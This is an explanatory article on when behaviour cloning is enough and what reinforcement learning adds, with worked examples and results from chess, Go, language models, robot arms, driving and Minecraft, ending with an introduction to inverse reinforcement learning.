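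The experiment used three simulated robot-arm tasks, with a scripted program as the demonstrator. The table shows how often each method succeeded with the same amount of data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

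The noisy data included failed attempts, and most of the improvement came from adding them. A cloning system would copy the failures, whereas offline RL can use their low rewards to learn what to avoid.

The results were much closer when the demonstrators were people controlling a simulated hand. Offline RL succeeded more often at hammering (78% against 71%), cloning did better at opening a door (86% against 79%), and the two were about equal at turning a pen. Neither ever moved an object to a target. Offline RL needed careful tuning to get these results, and without it did worse than cloning on the first three tasks.

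More data does not always help offline RL either. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that many standard offline methods scaled poorly on long, complex tasks, even with roughly a billion examples. Shortening the effective horizon helped the methods improve with more data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trying behaviour cloning first in any offline study. If offline RL can't beat it, the data may contain too little information to allow an improvement, or the method may have overfitted its value estimates.

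A large archive might therefore remove the need for practice, but offline RL still needs someone to score the recordings.

### The argument from enough data

The argument for relying on imitation alone is more ambitious, because it says that enough human data makes both rewards and practice unnecessary. It has four premises:

1. The aim is to act as well as people, not better.
2. The records contain the information the learner needs.
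3. The records cover the situations the learner will bring about.
4. The learner can acquire the behaviour from the amount of data available.

If all four premises are true, a copy of human behaviour is good enough. Reinforcement learning might still be useful, for instance if demonstrations were expensive, but it would not be necessary. If a premise is false, reinforcement learning is not necessarily the remedy.

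Premise 2 fails when the demonstrators knew something that the records leave out, like the tip about the prize. If the driver pulled over because of a siren, adding a microphone would help the company more than adding a reward. Premise 3 fails when the learner's mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations. DAgger can handle this without a reward, so this failure shows only that the learner may need practice.

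Premise 4 depends on how rare the important situations are. If 3,000 cars each record an hour of driving a day, at ten moments a second, the archive grows by 108 million moments a day. A hazard that occurs once in a billion moments will appear about three times a month, and one that occurs once in a trillion will appear about once in 25 years. The company can buy more cars, but at some point it has to rely on the policy responding sensibly to hazards that resemble the recorded ones.

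Whether to accept Premise 1 depends partly on what the system is for. A company might be content with cars that drive as well as its drivers, but someone who wants a new proof or a better medical treatment would want more than people already do. "As well as people" is also ambiguous. A system that simply copies an archive of mixed quality is about as good as the average contributor, which may not be good enough if many contributors are unskilled. Premise 1 would matter less if copying alone could produce a system that outperforms the people in the data.

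### How a copy can outplay the people it copies

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use their title word for a model that earns a higher average reward than the best of the people who produced its data. They first show that plain imitation can't achieve this if each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. A perfect clone then behaves like a demonstrator picked at random. With k demonstrators whose average rewards are R₁ to R_k, its own average is

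(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

which cannot be higher than the best of them.

The result changes if engineers make the clone less random by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the clone takes each action as often as it predicts a demonstrator would. Close to zero, it almost always takes the action it predicts is most likely. Suppose a chess position offers five moves, and each player in the data plays the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the clone also plays the best move 40% of the time. Close to zero, it almost always plays the best move, even though every player missed it more often than not. The effect is the same as a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are spread across the other four.

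Now suppose the position contains a trap. Again 40% of players find the best move, but the other 60% all play the same tempting mistake. At a temperature close to zero, the clone makes that mistake every time, so it does worse than a player picked at random. Recording more games would not help, because the clone has already learned correctly which move is most popular.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three models, limiting the first to games by players rated up to 1000, the second to 1300, and the third to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board or the rules. They were then rated by their results against Stockfish, a chess engine. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500. At that rating, the first model would win roughly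 nine games in ten against the best players in its training data.

Most of this gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

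The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that those players chose less varied moves in common positions, and suggest that this is why. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

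In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the voting effect with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each expert was right about 20% of the facts, but a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, but Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't always correct their errors.

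They describe two other ways in which a copy can beat its sources. One relies on people writing more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a plain copy gives the right answer with probability

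0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

in both fields. It beats both people even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the demonstrators are equally likely to answer any question. The advantage disappears if the lawyer and the cryptographer write equally often about both fields.

Imitation can also sometimes go beyond repeating the best answer in the data by combining facts that no single person knew together. If one writer knows where a woman was born and another knows who governs that town, a model trained on text from both may be able to name who governs her birthplace, which neither writer knew. But the model still needs the separate facts and must have learned how to combine them.

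Imitation can outperform every individual in its data, without a reward or any practice, by combining what the contributors knew, as a vote does. Like a vote, it gives the wrong answer if they all share a mistake or if hardly any of them would play the best move.

### Human games and self-play in Go

Imitating human data can fall well short when the aim is to win, as the history of the Go program AlphaGo shows. Silver (2016) describes training a network in the original AlphaGo to predict expert moves, then improving it with reinforcement learning on games against itself, which changed the training objective from accurate prediction to winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games.

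For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained a network with the same architecture to predict moves in a large collection of amateur games. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. A prediction test can understate a strong player's ability because a move that differs from the professional's counts as an error even if it is better.

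AlphaGo Zero also learned by copying, though not from people. In each position, a search program used the network to look ahead and usually found stronger moves than the network's first choices. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small term against overfitting. In the first part, z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. The second part is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search's move probabilities π as the demonstration and the network's own probabilities p as the copy. The improved network then made the next search stronger. The search therefore served as a demonstrator that kept improving, and it could improve because the rules of Go determine who has won.

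Silver and colleagues wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to copy it. Their results support this for pure imitation, but they don't show that starting from human games is harmful. AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games before self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so this match can't isolate the effect of the human games. Go also makes practice unusually easy, since a computer can simulate games exactly and score each one without error. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days.

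### The dispute between Sutton and Patel

The same question came up again with language models, which begin by imitating human text. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that this is the wrong place to start. Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, put to him the common view that imitation gives a model a good "prior", meaning a reasonable starting point for learning from experience. Sutton's answer goes roughly like this:

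1. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or right.
2. What counts as the right action depends on a goal.
3. A model that predicts text has no goal, so nothing counts as the right thing for it to say.
4. Its predictions therefore cannot be prior knowledge about the right thing to say.

Patel replied that the model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton did not accept this as a substantive goal, because predicting the tokens in a text does not influence them.

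The chess models suggest that the third step of Sutton's argument needs qualifying. Nobody rewarded them for winning, yet they outplayed the people they copied. Those people were trying to win, and copying their moves gave the models some of the benefit of that goal. A system can therefore act well by a standard that was not used in its training. But imitation gives a model no measure of how good its own moves are, so it can't improve through further play unless somebody adds a reward. Sutton's argument is better at explaining why imitation stops improving than at showing that it can't be a useful start.

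Patel expanded on his view about a week later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argued that imitation is itself reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token.

Whether this is right depends on the exact reward. If the reward is log π(a | s), maximising it is the same as behaviour cloning, because it is the cloning loss with the sign reversed. If the model instead earns one point whenever its choice matches the recorded one, the reward favours always making the most common choice. At the yellow light, where 70% of drivers braked, a policy that always brakes averages 0.7 points, while one that brakes 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Both rewards measure agreement with people, and the episode ends before the choice has any consequences, so the mathematical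 similarity doesn't resolve Sutton's objection.

Patel accepts that predicting people is not the same as learning what is true, but he thinks it matters more whether predicting people helps a model learn from real results later. As evidence, he cites models that were first trained to predict people and later reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of reinforcement learning. He thinks they could not have done so without that initial training.

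Starting from human data can make a large difference when rewards are rare. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and the learner gets a reward only for a complete solution. If it picks each step at random from ten options, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will practically never see a reward. If imitation has taught it to get each step right 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. AlphaGo Zero did not need human data to get started, because every game of Go ends with a winner even when both sides play badly.

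Sutton conceded in the interview that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always had been, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and then lose to methods that make better use of computation. AlphaGo Master is a partial exception, since it was superhuman before a program without human data overtook it. Patel expects something similar with language models. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which civilisation needed on the way to better sources of energy, and thinks systems that learn from scratch will probably win eventually.

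By 2026, Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice they had been enemies. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that the fluent use of language was 20% or a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint was now that the models' weights, the numbers they learn in training, never change once people start using the models. Javed said developers could train a model on as much human data as they liked, provided it kept learning afterwards.

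Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance. An assistant has to find out what its particular user wants, and a robot has to adapt as its motors wear out. No dataset collected beforehand can contain these facts, because they don't exist until the assistant or robot is in use.

Sutton therefore rejects premise 1, since he wants systems that find out for themselves what works. The big world hypothesis contradicts premises 2 and 3, that the records contain the necessary information and cover the situations the learner will meet. Patel also rejects premise 1, because he wants systems that surpass people, and he worries about premise 4, since human data will run out and current models need an enormous amount of it. Neither believes that human data makes reinforcement learning unnecessary,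 but they disagree about whether a system that will eventually learn from experience should begin by copying people.

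## What reinforcement learning has added where human data were plentiful

Developers of most current systems first train a policy to imitate people, then train it further with reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of reinforcement learning by testing the policy before and after that stage.

That difference can mean that the learner does something it could never do before, succeeds more often at something it already managed sometimes, or copes with a situation that the recordings hardly covered. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task on 40% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. Training that raises its success rate to 90% makes it about as likely to succeed in one attempt as it used to be in five. The robot is then more reliable, but it hasn't necessarily learned a new skill.

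The reinforcement learning stage also uses resources that the imitation stage did not, such as extra computation, new attempts at the task, and a person or program to score them, so a before-and-after test does not show whether putting the same effort into more demonstrations would have helped as much.

### Language: worked examples against practice

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good answers that someone prepared in advance, which is behaviour cloning on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

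In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. They gave a model with 11 billion parameters some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. In the first task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards arithmetically to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model followed directions through a city. It could choose compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but turns such as "slightly left" in the test. In both tasks, the instructions stated the new rule.

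The results below, all under the new rules, show the share of hands solved for the card task and the share of correct steps for the navigation task.

| Task | Shared starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
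| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the gap in these results is there because supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. In the text version of the navigation task, it lowered the model's score by 79.5 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 11. A model that has learned to answer with compass directions regardless of the instructions will get almost every step wrong when the permitted answers are "left" and "right", even if it can work out the route.

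Another test by Chu and colleagues is better evidence that reinforcement learning helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained the model on routes in New York and tested it in other cities, keeping the permitted actions the same. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much supervised fine-tuning the model had already received. Without any, the model's answers were so long and disorganised that the checking program could not extract anything to reward, and every run failed. Too much supervised fine-tuning also led to failure, because reinforcement learning could not undo the model's overfitting to the training rule.

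The two methods had equal computation but not equal information, because in the reinforcement learning runs a program checked each answer and the model could try again after seeing the result. With ten rounds of checking, performance on the card task under the new rule improved by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 with one round. The demonstrations also covered only one rule, so the study does not show how well imitation would have done with examples of several rules.

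Later studies have made the contrast less sharp. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that Chu and colleagues trained for a relatively short time, and that other comparisons used examples of uneven quality or weak starting models. It also notes that many such studies measure whether fine-tuning damages abilities the model already had, rather than whether it teaches new ones. The navigation results measure this kind of damage.

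*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of the gap in generalization to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the examples. It also cites evidence that fairly small models can reason better after copying a stronger model's answers than after being trained with reinforcement learning themselves. This does not always count against reinforcement learning, since the stronger model may have learned to produce those answers through reinforcement learning.

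*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studied models that call software tools and have to write each input in the right language. With equal training budgets, reinforcement learning had only a modest lead over supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers instead compared the best version of each model, chosen on validation data, supervised fine-tuning produced correct calls 67.4% of the time on one part of the data, compared with 55.3% for reinforcement learning and 61.3% for the two in sequence.

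*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning handled new combinations of familiar parts better than supervised fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning tended to copy combinations common in training, and rewarding the final outcome reduced that tendency.

The claim in Chu and colleagues' title is therefore too general. Reinforcement learning has the clearest advantage over imitation when the test differs from the examples but a program can still score the answers. When the examples already show what the test requires, careful imitation can do as well or better.

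### Does skill at predicting text measure capability?

Small controlled tests can't show how much reinforcement learning contributes to the strongest language models, but an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 gives a rough idea. It concerned pretraining loss, the average next-token prediction loss on text the model has not seen. Developers measure this loss after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, and lower is better for both.

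Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other methods in modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki also published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. But OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning after pretraining, so these figures do not show that better prediction alone was enough to solve those problems.

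Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so models with the same loss can differ a great deal in ability. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article. The last column is Anthropic's own index of capability.

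| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o without predicting text any better.

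Reinforcement learning may not account for all of those 15.5 points. Companies often change other parts of training between models, and o1 also uses more computation on each question because it writes out its reasoning. Training taught it to use that computation well, but a single score can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra computation.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure the contribution of everything after pretraining. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's benchmark score from its release date and its perplexity before the later training. For a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the later stages account for about

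6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

of the progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly depended on whether Ivanov measured perplexity on computer code, web pages or other text. It may not apply to the leading companies' private models, as Ivanov acknowledges, and reinforcement learning is only one of the later improvements that it covers.

The timing of recent progress also suggests that reinforcement learning has made a large contribution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time leading labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Other things changed in the same period, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

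Prediction has also kept improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If better prediction makes models more capable, as Ivanov's formula implies, reinforcement learning has added to the gains from pretraining without replacing them. However, the loss does not measure how much of the training text people wrote.

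### Robotics: more demonstrations or more practice?

Robot experiments are much smaller, which makes it easier to see what extra demonstrations can do. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested several imitation methods on a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The methods included ACT, which learned this task from scratch, and π0.5, a model already trained on a large collection of robot data.

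| Demonstrations | ACT, successes | π0.5, successes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts and delivered nearly every ball it picked up. The average demonstration lasted 17 seconds, so in this task the robot learned the skill and most of the reliability it needed from about 28 minutes of human data, without any reward or practice.

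It is less clear why π0.5 levelled off near 70%. Cowling used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so a model trained on 200 demonstrations went through each one fewer times than a model trained on fewer. The levelling off may therefore reflect too little training rather than a limit of imitation. In *FOMI* (2026), the same model kept improving on tasks that require careful contact with objects. Its average success rate rose from 42.0% with 25 demonstrations per task to 59.1% with 50 and 78.4% with 100.

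Additional demonstrations help more in some conditions than in others. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports that success at normal speed rose from 27% with 50 demonstrations to 100% with 297, but that success at double speed had no clear relationship to the number of demonstrations.

Cowling also found a failure that more data did not fix. The demonstrations typically began with about three seconds of stillness before the operator moved. The Diffusion Policy method apparently learned to copy this, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle seconds and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. A reward for finishing the task would have penalised the frozen arm, but editing the demonstrations was enough.

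Other researchers keep the number of demonstrations small and let the robot learn from its own attempts. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, which it trained with a method called RECAP. The training data include demonstrations, the robot's attempts, and corrections from experts who take over when it struggles. A second network estimates the value of each situation, meaning how close the robot is to success. The method then compares the value before and after each short sequence of actions. In the version used by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, the calculation is

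advantage = rewards during the sequence + value afterwards − value before.

If the value rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and there is no reward yet, the advantage is 0.15. The policy learns from all the sequences, each labeled with whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is in use, engineers set the label to "above". The policy still learns by predicting recorded actions, but the reward determines which of them it should reproduce.

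Physical Intelligence reported that RECAP more than doubled the amount of work π\*0.6 completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failure rate. Those gains came partly from the experts' corrections, which are new human data. When Chen and colleagues tested RECAP without corrections on five tasks of their own, using a different starting policy, the success rate rose from 41.3% to 61.3%.

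They thought that RECAP gained so little here because a failed attempt shows what to avoid but not what would have worked. Their own method works out a better action for each failure:

1. Find a moment in a successful attempt that looks similar and seems about equally close to success.
2. Use it to generate several possible actions for the moment of failure.
3. Predict the result of each action with a model of how objects move.
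4. Add the action with the best predicted result to the training data, as if someone had demonstrated it.

The robots started with 25 demonstrations per task and made two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, but did not correct the robots. Average success over seven tasks rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, average success was 41.3% at first, 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two.

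Chen and colleagues put the robot back into 30 of the situations where it had failed and had it carry out a proposed correction. The action with the best predicted result led to success 19 times, the middle-ranked action 10 times, and the lowest-ranked action once. The original policy typically failed again from such situations, so the corrections not only made the robot more reliable but also taught it to handle cases that the demonstrations had not covered. The method worked best when the robot was still close to a successful attempt. After larger deviations, there was often no similar success to learn from.

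The policies behind the 40% and 81% results did not have the same data. The first had only the 25 demonstrations, while the second also had 40 attempts per task and models trained on about 400 earlier robot runs. When Chen and colleagues held the attempts fixed and left out only the corrections, success fell from 85.3% to 62.7%.

Besides showing a robot which actions to copy, videos of people can teach it what actions do. The model that predicted how objects would move was first trained on videos of people handling objects, as were the policy and the value network. Without this pretraining, the final success rate was only 52.0%.

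*Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced Q-Planning, which leaves the cloned policy unchanged. The clone proposes several dozen short sequences of actions, and a separate network estimates Q, the chance of success after each one, with some allowance for delay. The robot carries out an average of the proposals weighted by e^Q, so a proposal with an estimate of 0.9 counts about 1.8 times as much as one with 0.3. After every 20 attempts, the researchers update only the Q network, using failures as well as successes.

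The method was tested on a two-armed robot with 100 demonstrations per task. The last column shows results for the robot when it learned by cloning its own successful attempts, without using the failures.

| Task | Clone | Q estimated from demonstrations only | Q-Planning after five rounds | Cloning successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

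Using the demonstrations to judge the clone's proposals produced half of the improvement in cup stacking, before any practice. Most of the rest depended on learning from failures.

Q-Planning mainly makes the clone more reliable. Giridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't discover an action that the clone would practically never propose. The original clone put the card in the wallet in 25% of attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Q-Planning achieved a similar rate, 80%, with a single attempt.

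*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a real robot improved cloned policies on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. But neither Q-Planning nor Chen and colleagues' method was compared with a clone trained on an equivalent amount of new human data. In Cowling's experiment, doubling the demonstrations from 50 to 100 also doubled ACT's success rate. These studies used different robots and tasks, so their results are hard to compare, and it remains unclear when an hour of practice improves a policy more than an hour of demonstrations.

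### Driving: dangerous situations and long routes

Driving companies have much larger archives, so a shortage of demonstrations should be less of a problem for them. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation did well in ordinary situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward for safe driving reduced failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38%. Both policies learned from the same recordings, but the one with reinforcement learning also practiced in a simulator.

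Imitation has since improved with scale. In 2025, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo reported in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that performance rose predictably with computation on a dataset of 500,000 hours of driving, including in tests where the model controlled a simulated car and its own mistakes affected what came next.

Long routes are still difficult. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier systems, including some that had learned from large collections of demonstrations, failed every route in a set of long, complicated ones in the driving simulator CARLA. Reinforcement learning after imitation improved performance on every measure in the test.

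A fairly competent driving policy can still score zero on long routes. If a policy handles 95% of difficult encounters, it will complete a route containing 60 of them without a failure only 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. If it handled 99%, it would do so 55% of the time. A large improvement on long routes may therefore come from a small gain in reliability at each encounter, without any new skill.

Some systems now learn to drive without copying humans. In 2025, researchers at Apple published *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, in which simulated drivers learned by driving among copies of themselves over a total of 1.6 billion kilometres. The resulting policy outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks, including tests based on recorded human traffic, although its training included no human driving.

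*DriveZero* (2026) extends this approach to driving from camera images. It first trains a policy, DriveRL, from scratch by reinforcement learning. DriveRL scored higher than a replay of the human driver's recorded route on all six versions of the nuPlan benchmark in which the policy controls the car. The camera-based system, DriveZero, scored higher than the human driver on the NAVSIMv1 benchmark.

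These results show that a system can drive well in simulation without copying human drivers. DriveRL still relied on human data, because the situations it practiced in came from recordings of real traffic. A higher benchmark score also does not guarantee safer driving on real roads, since the score covers only what the benchmark's designers chose to measure.

Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation when a policy works from images. *OPTED* (2026) explains that it typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, and that a simulator has to produce realistic images at every step. The paper proposes a method similar to DAgger, in which a teacher labels the situations the learner reaches. The teacher does not need images, so the simulator only has to render them while the learner is driving.

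Recordings of human drivers taking over from the system are a cheaper source of information. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) compares two ways of using them in five kinds of difficult situation. The original policy succeeded in 70.87% of tests. Imitating the takeovers directly raised this to 75.30%, while a method that first improved the drivers' imperfect responses according to set objectives reached 81.60%. Both methods used takeover data, so the larger gain came from not treating every correction as ideal.

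In one test, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original policy braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the improved policy braked earlier and reached about 3.8 metres per second squared. Under constant braking from 10 metres per second, a car would stop in 20 metres at the lower rate and about 13 metres at the higher one. The objectives helped less in some other situations, and the researchers suggest that a fixed set cannot suit every interaction between drivers.

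In driving, reinforcement learning has helped most where human recordings are scarce, as in near-collisions, and where the car faces a small chance of error many times. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where a car can crash thousands of times while it learns.

### Video games: from human videos to cheaper practice

Minecraft is a harder test of whether practice can add new skills, because some goals take many steps before any success is visible. In 2022, OpenAI released Video PreTraining (VPT), an agent that learned the game from videos of people playing. The researchers collected about 2,000 hours of play with every key press and mouse movement recorded. They used these recordings to train a program to infer the controls in ordinary videos, then used it to label 70,000 hours of video from the internet. Behaviour cloning on the labelled videos produced an agent that could gather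 wood and make simple items. After further training with reinforcement learning, it became the first agent to make diamond tools, which reinforcement learning from scratch could not do at the time.

Reinforcement learning added a new skill, but more human data did not always give it a better start. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the model trained on the whole video archive, it failed to learn even the early steps towards a pickaxe. They suspected this was because the model often failed to finish crafting an item, and so could not progress to the next step. A version trained on the first few minutes of play did not have this problem, since players at that stage consistently make crafting tables and simple tools.

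Later agents have needed far less data or practice, as the figures in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) show:

| Minecraft agent | Recorded play, hours | Practice in the game, hours |
|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only | 72,000 | None |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 72,000 | 230,000 |
| Dreamer V3 | None | 1,400 |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | None |
| *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* | 3,000 | 140 |

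The agents did not all do the same tasks or use the same controls, so the table is not a ranking. Dreamer V3, for example, received its inventory directly as input and used simplified commands for crafting. It still learned to find diamonds without human data, which showed that VPT's human videos were useful as a shortcut but not necessary.

Dreamer 4 did its reinforcement learning inside a simulation learned from recorded play. It obtained diamonds without practising in the real game, and used about 1/29 as many hours of recordings as VPT. As in Chen and colleagues' robot study, the agent learned from recordings what its actions would do, then used the reward to help choose among them. A learner can thus practise by trial and error without acting in the real environment, if its simulation is accurate enough.

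Large-scale imitation is still useful when researchers want one agent to play many games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. On games the model had not seen, this pretraining improved task success by up to 52% in relative terms over a model trained from scratch, so a success rate of 30% could rise to about 46%. The study did not test how much reinforcement learning would have added.

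Scripted programs can also replace human players as demonstrators. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates games that exercise particular skills, has scripted programs play them, and trains a model to imitate their play. The method requires no new human play and no reinforcement learning in the game the model will eventually play. A shortage of human demonstrations therefore does not make reinforcement learning necessary if someone can write a program that demonstrates the skill.

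## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a program could recognise success, because a game ended in a win or a ball landed in the basket. When nobody can write such a test, IRL can look for a reward in the demonstrations instead. Most IRL methods repeat the same steps:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Work out how an agent pursuing that reward would act.
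3. Compare its behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Change the reward to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is itself a reinforcement learning or planning problem, and it comes up again whenever the reward changes.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Step 3 needs some way to measure behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each situation with a list of numbers called features, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the right-hand lane. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features,

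r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where each φ is a feature and each w is an unknown weight. The total reward of a run is then the same weighted sum of the run's feature totals. Two policies with the same average totals therefore earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

Suppose a commuter loses one point for each minute of travel and a further w points for each minute in heavy traffic. On half of her days she takes route A, which takes 20 minutes on clear roads. On the others she takes route B, which takes 15 minutes, six of them in heavy traffic. Her average trip lasts 17.5 minutes, three of them in heavy traffic, so her average score is −17.5 − 3w. A program that always takes a third route with those same figures gets the same score for any value of w. It therefore does as well as she does by her own standard, even though nobody has found out what w is.

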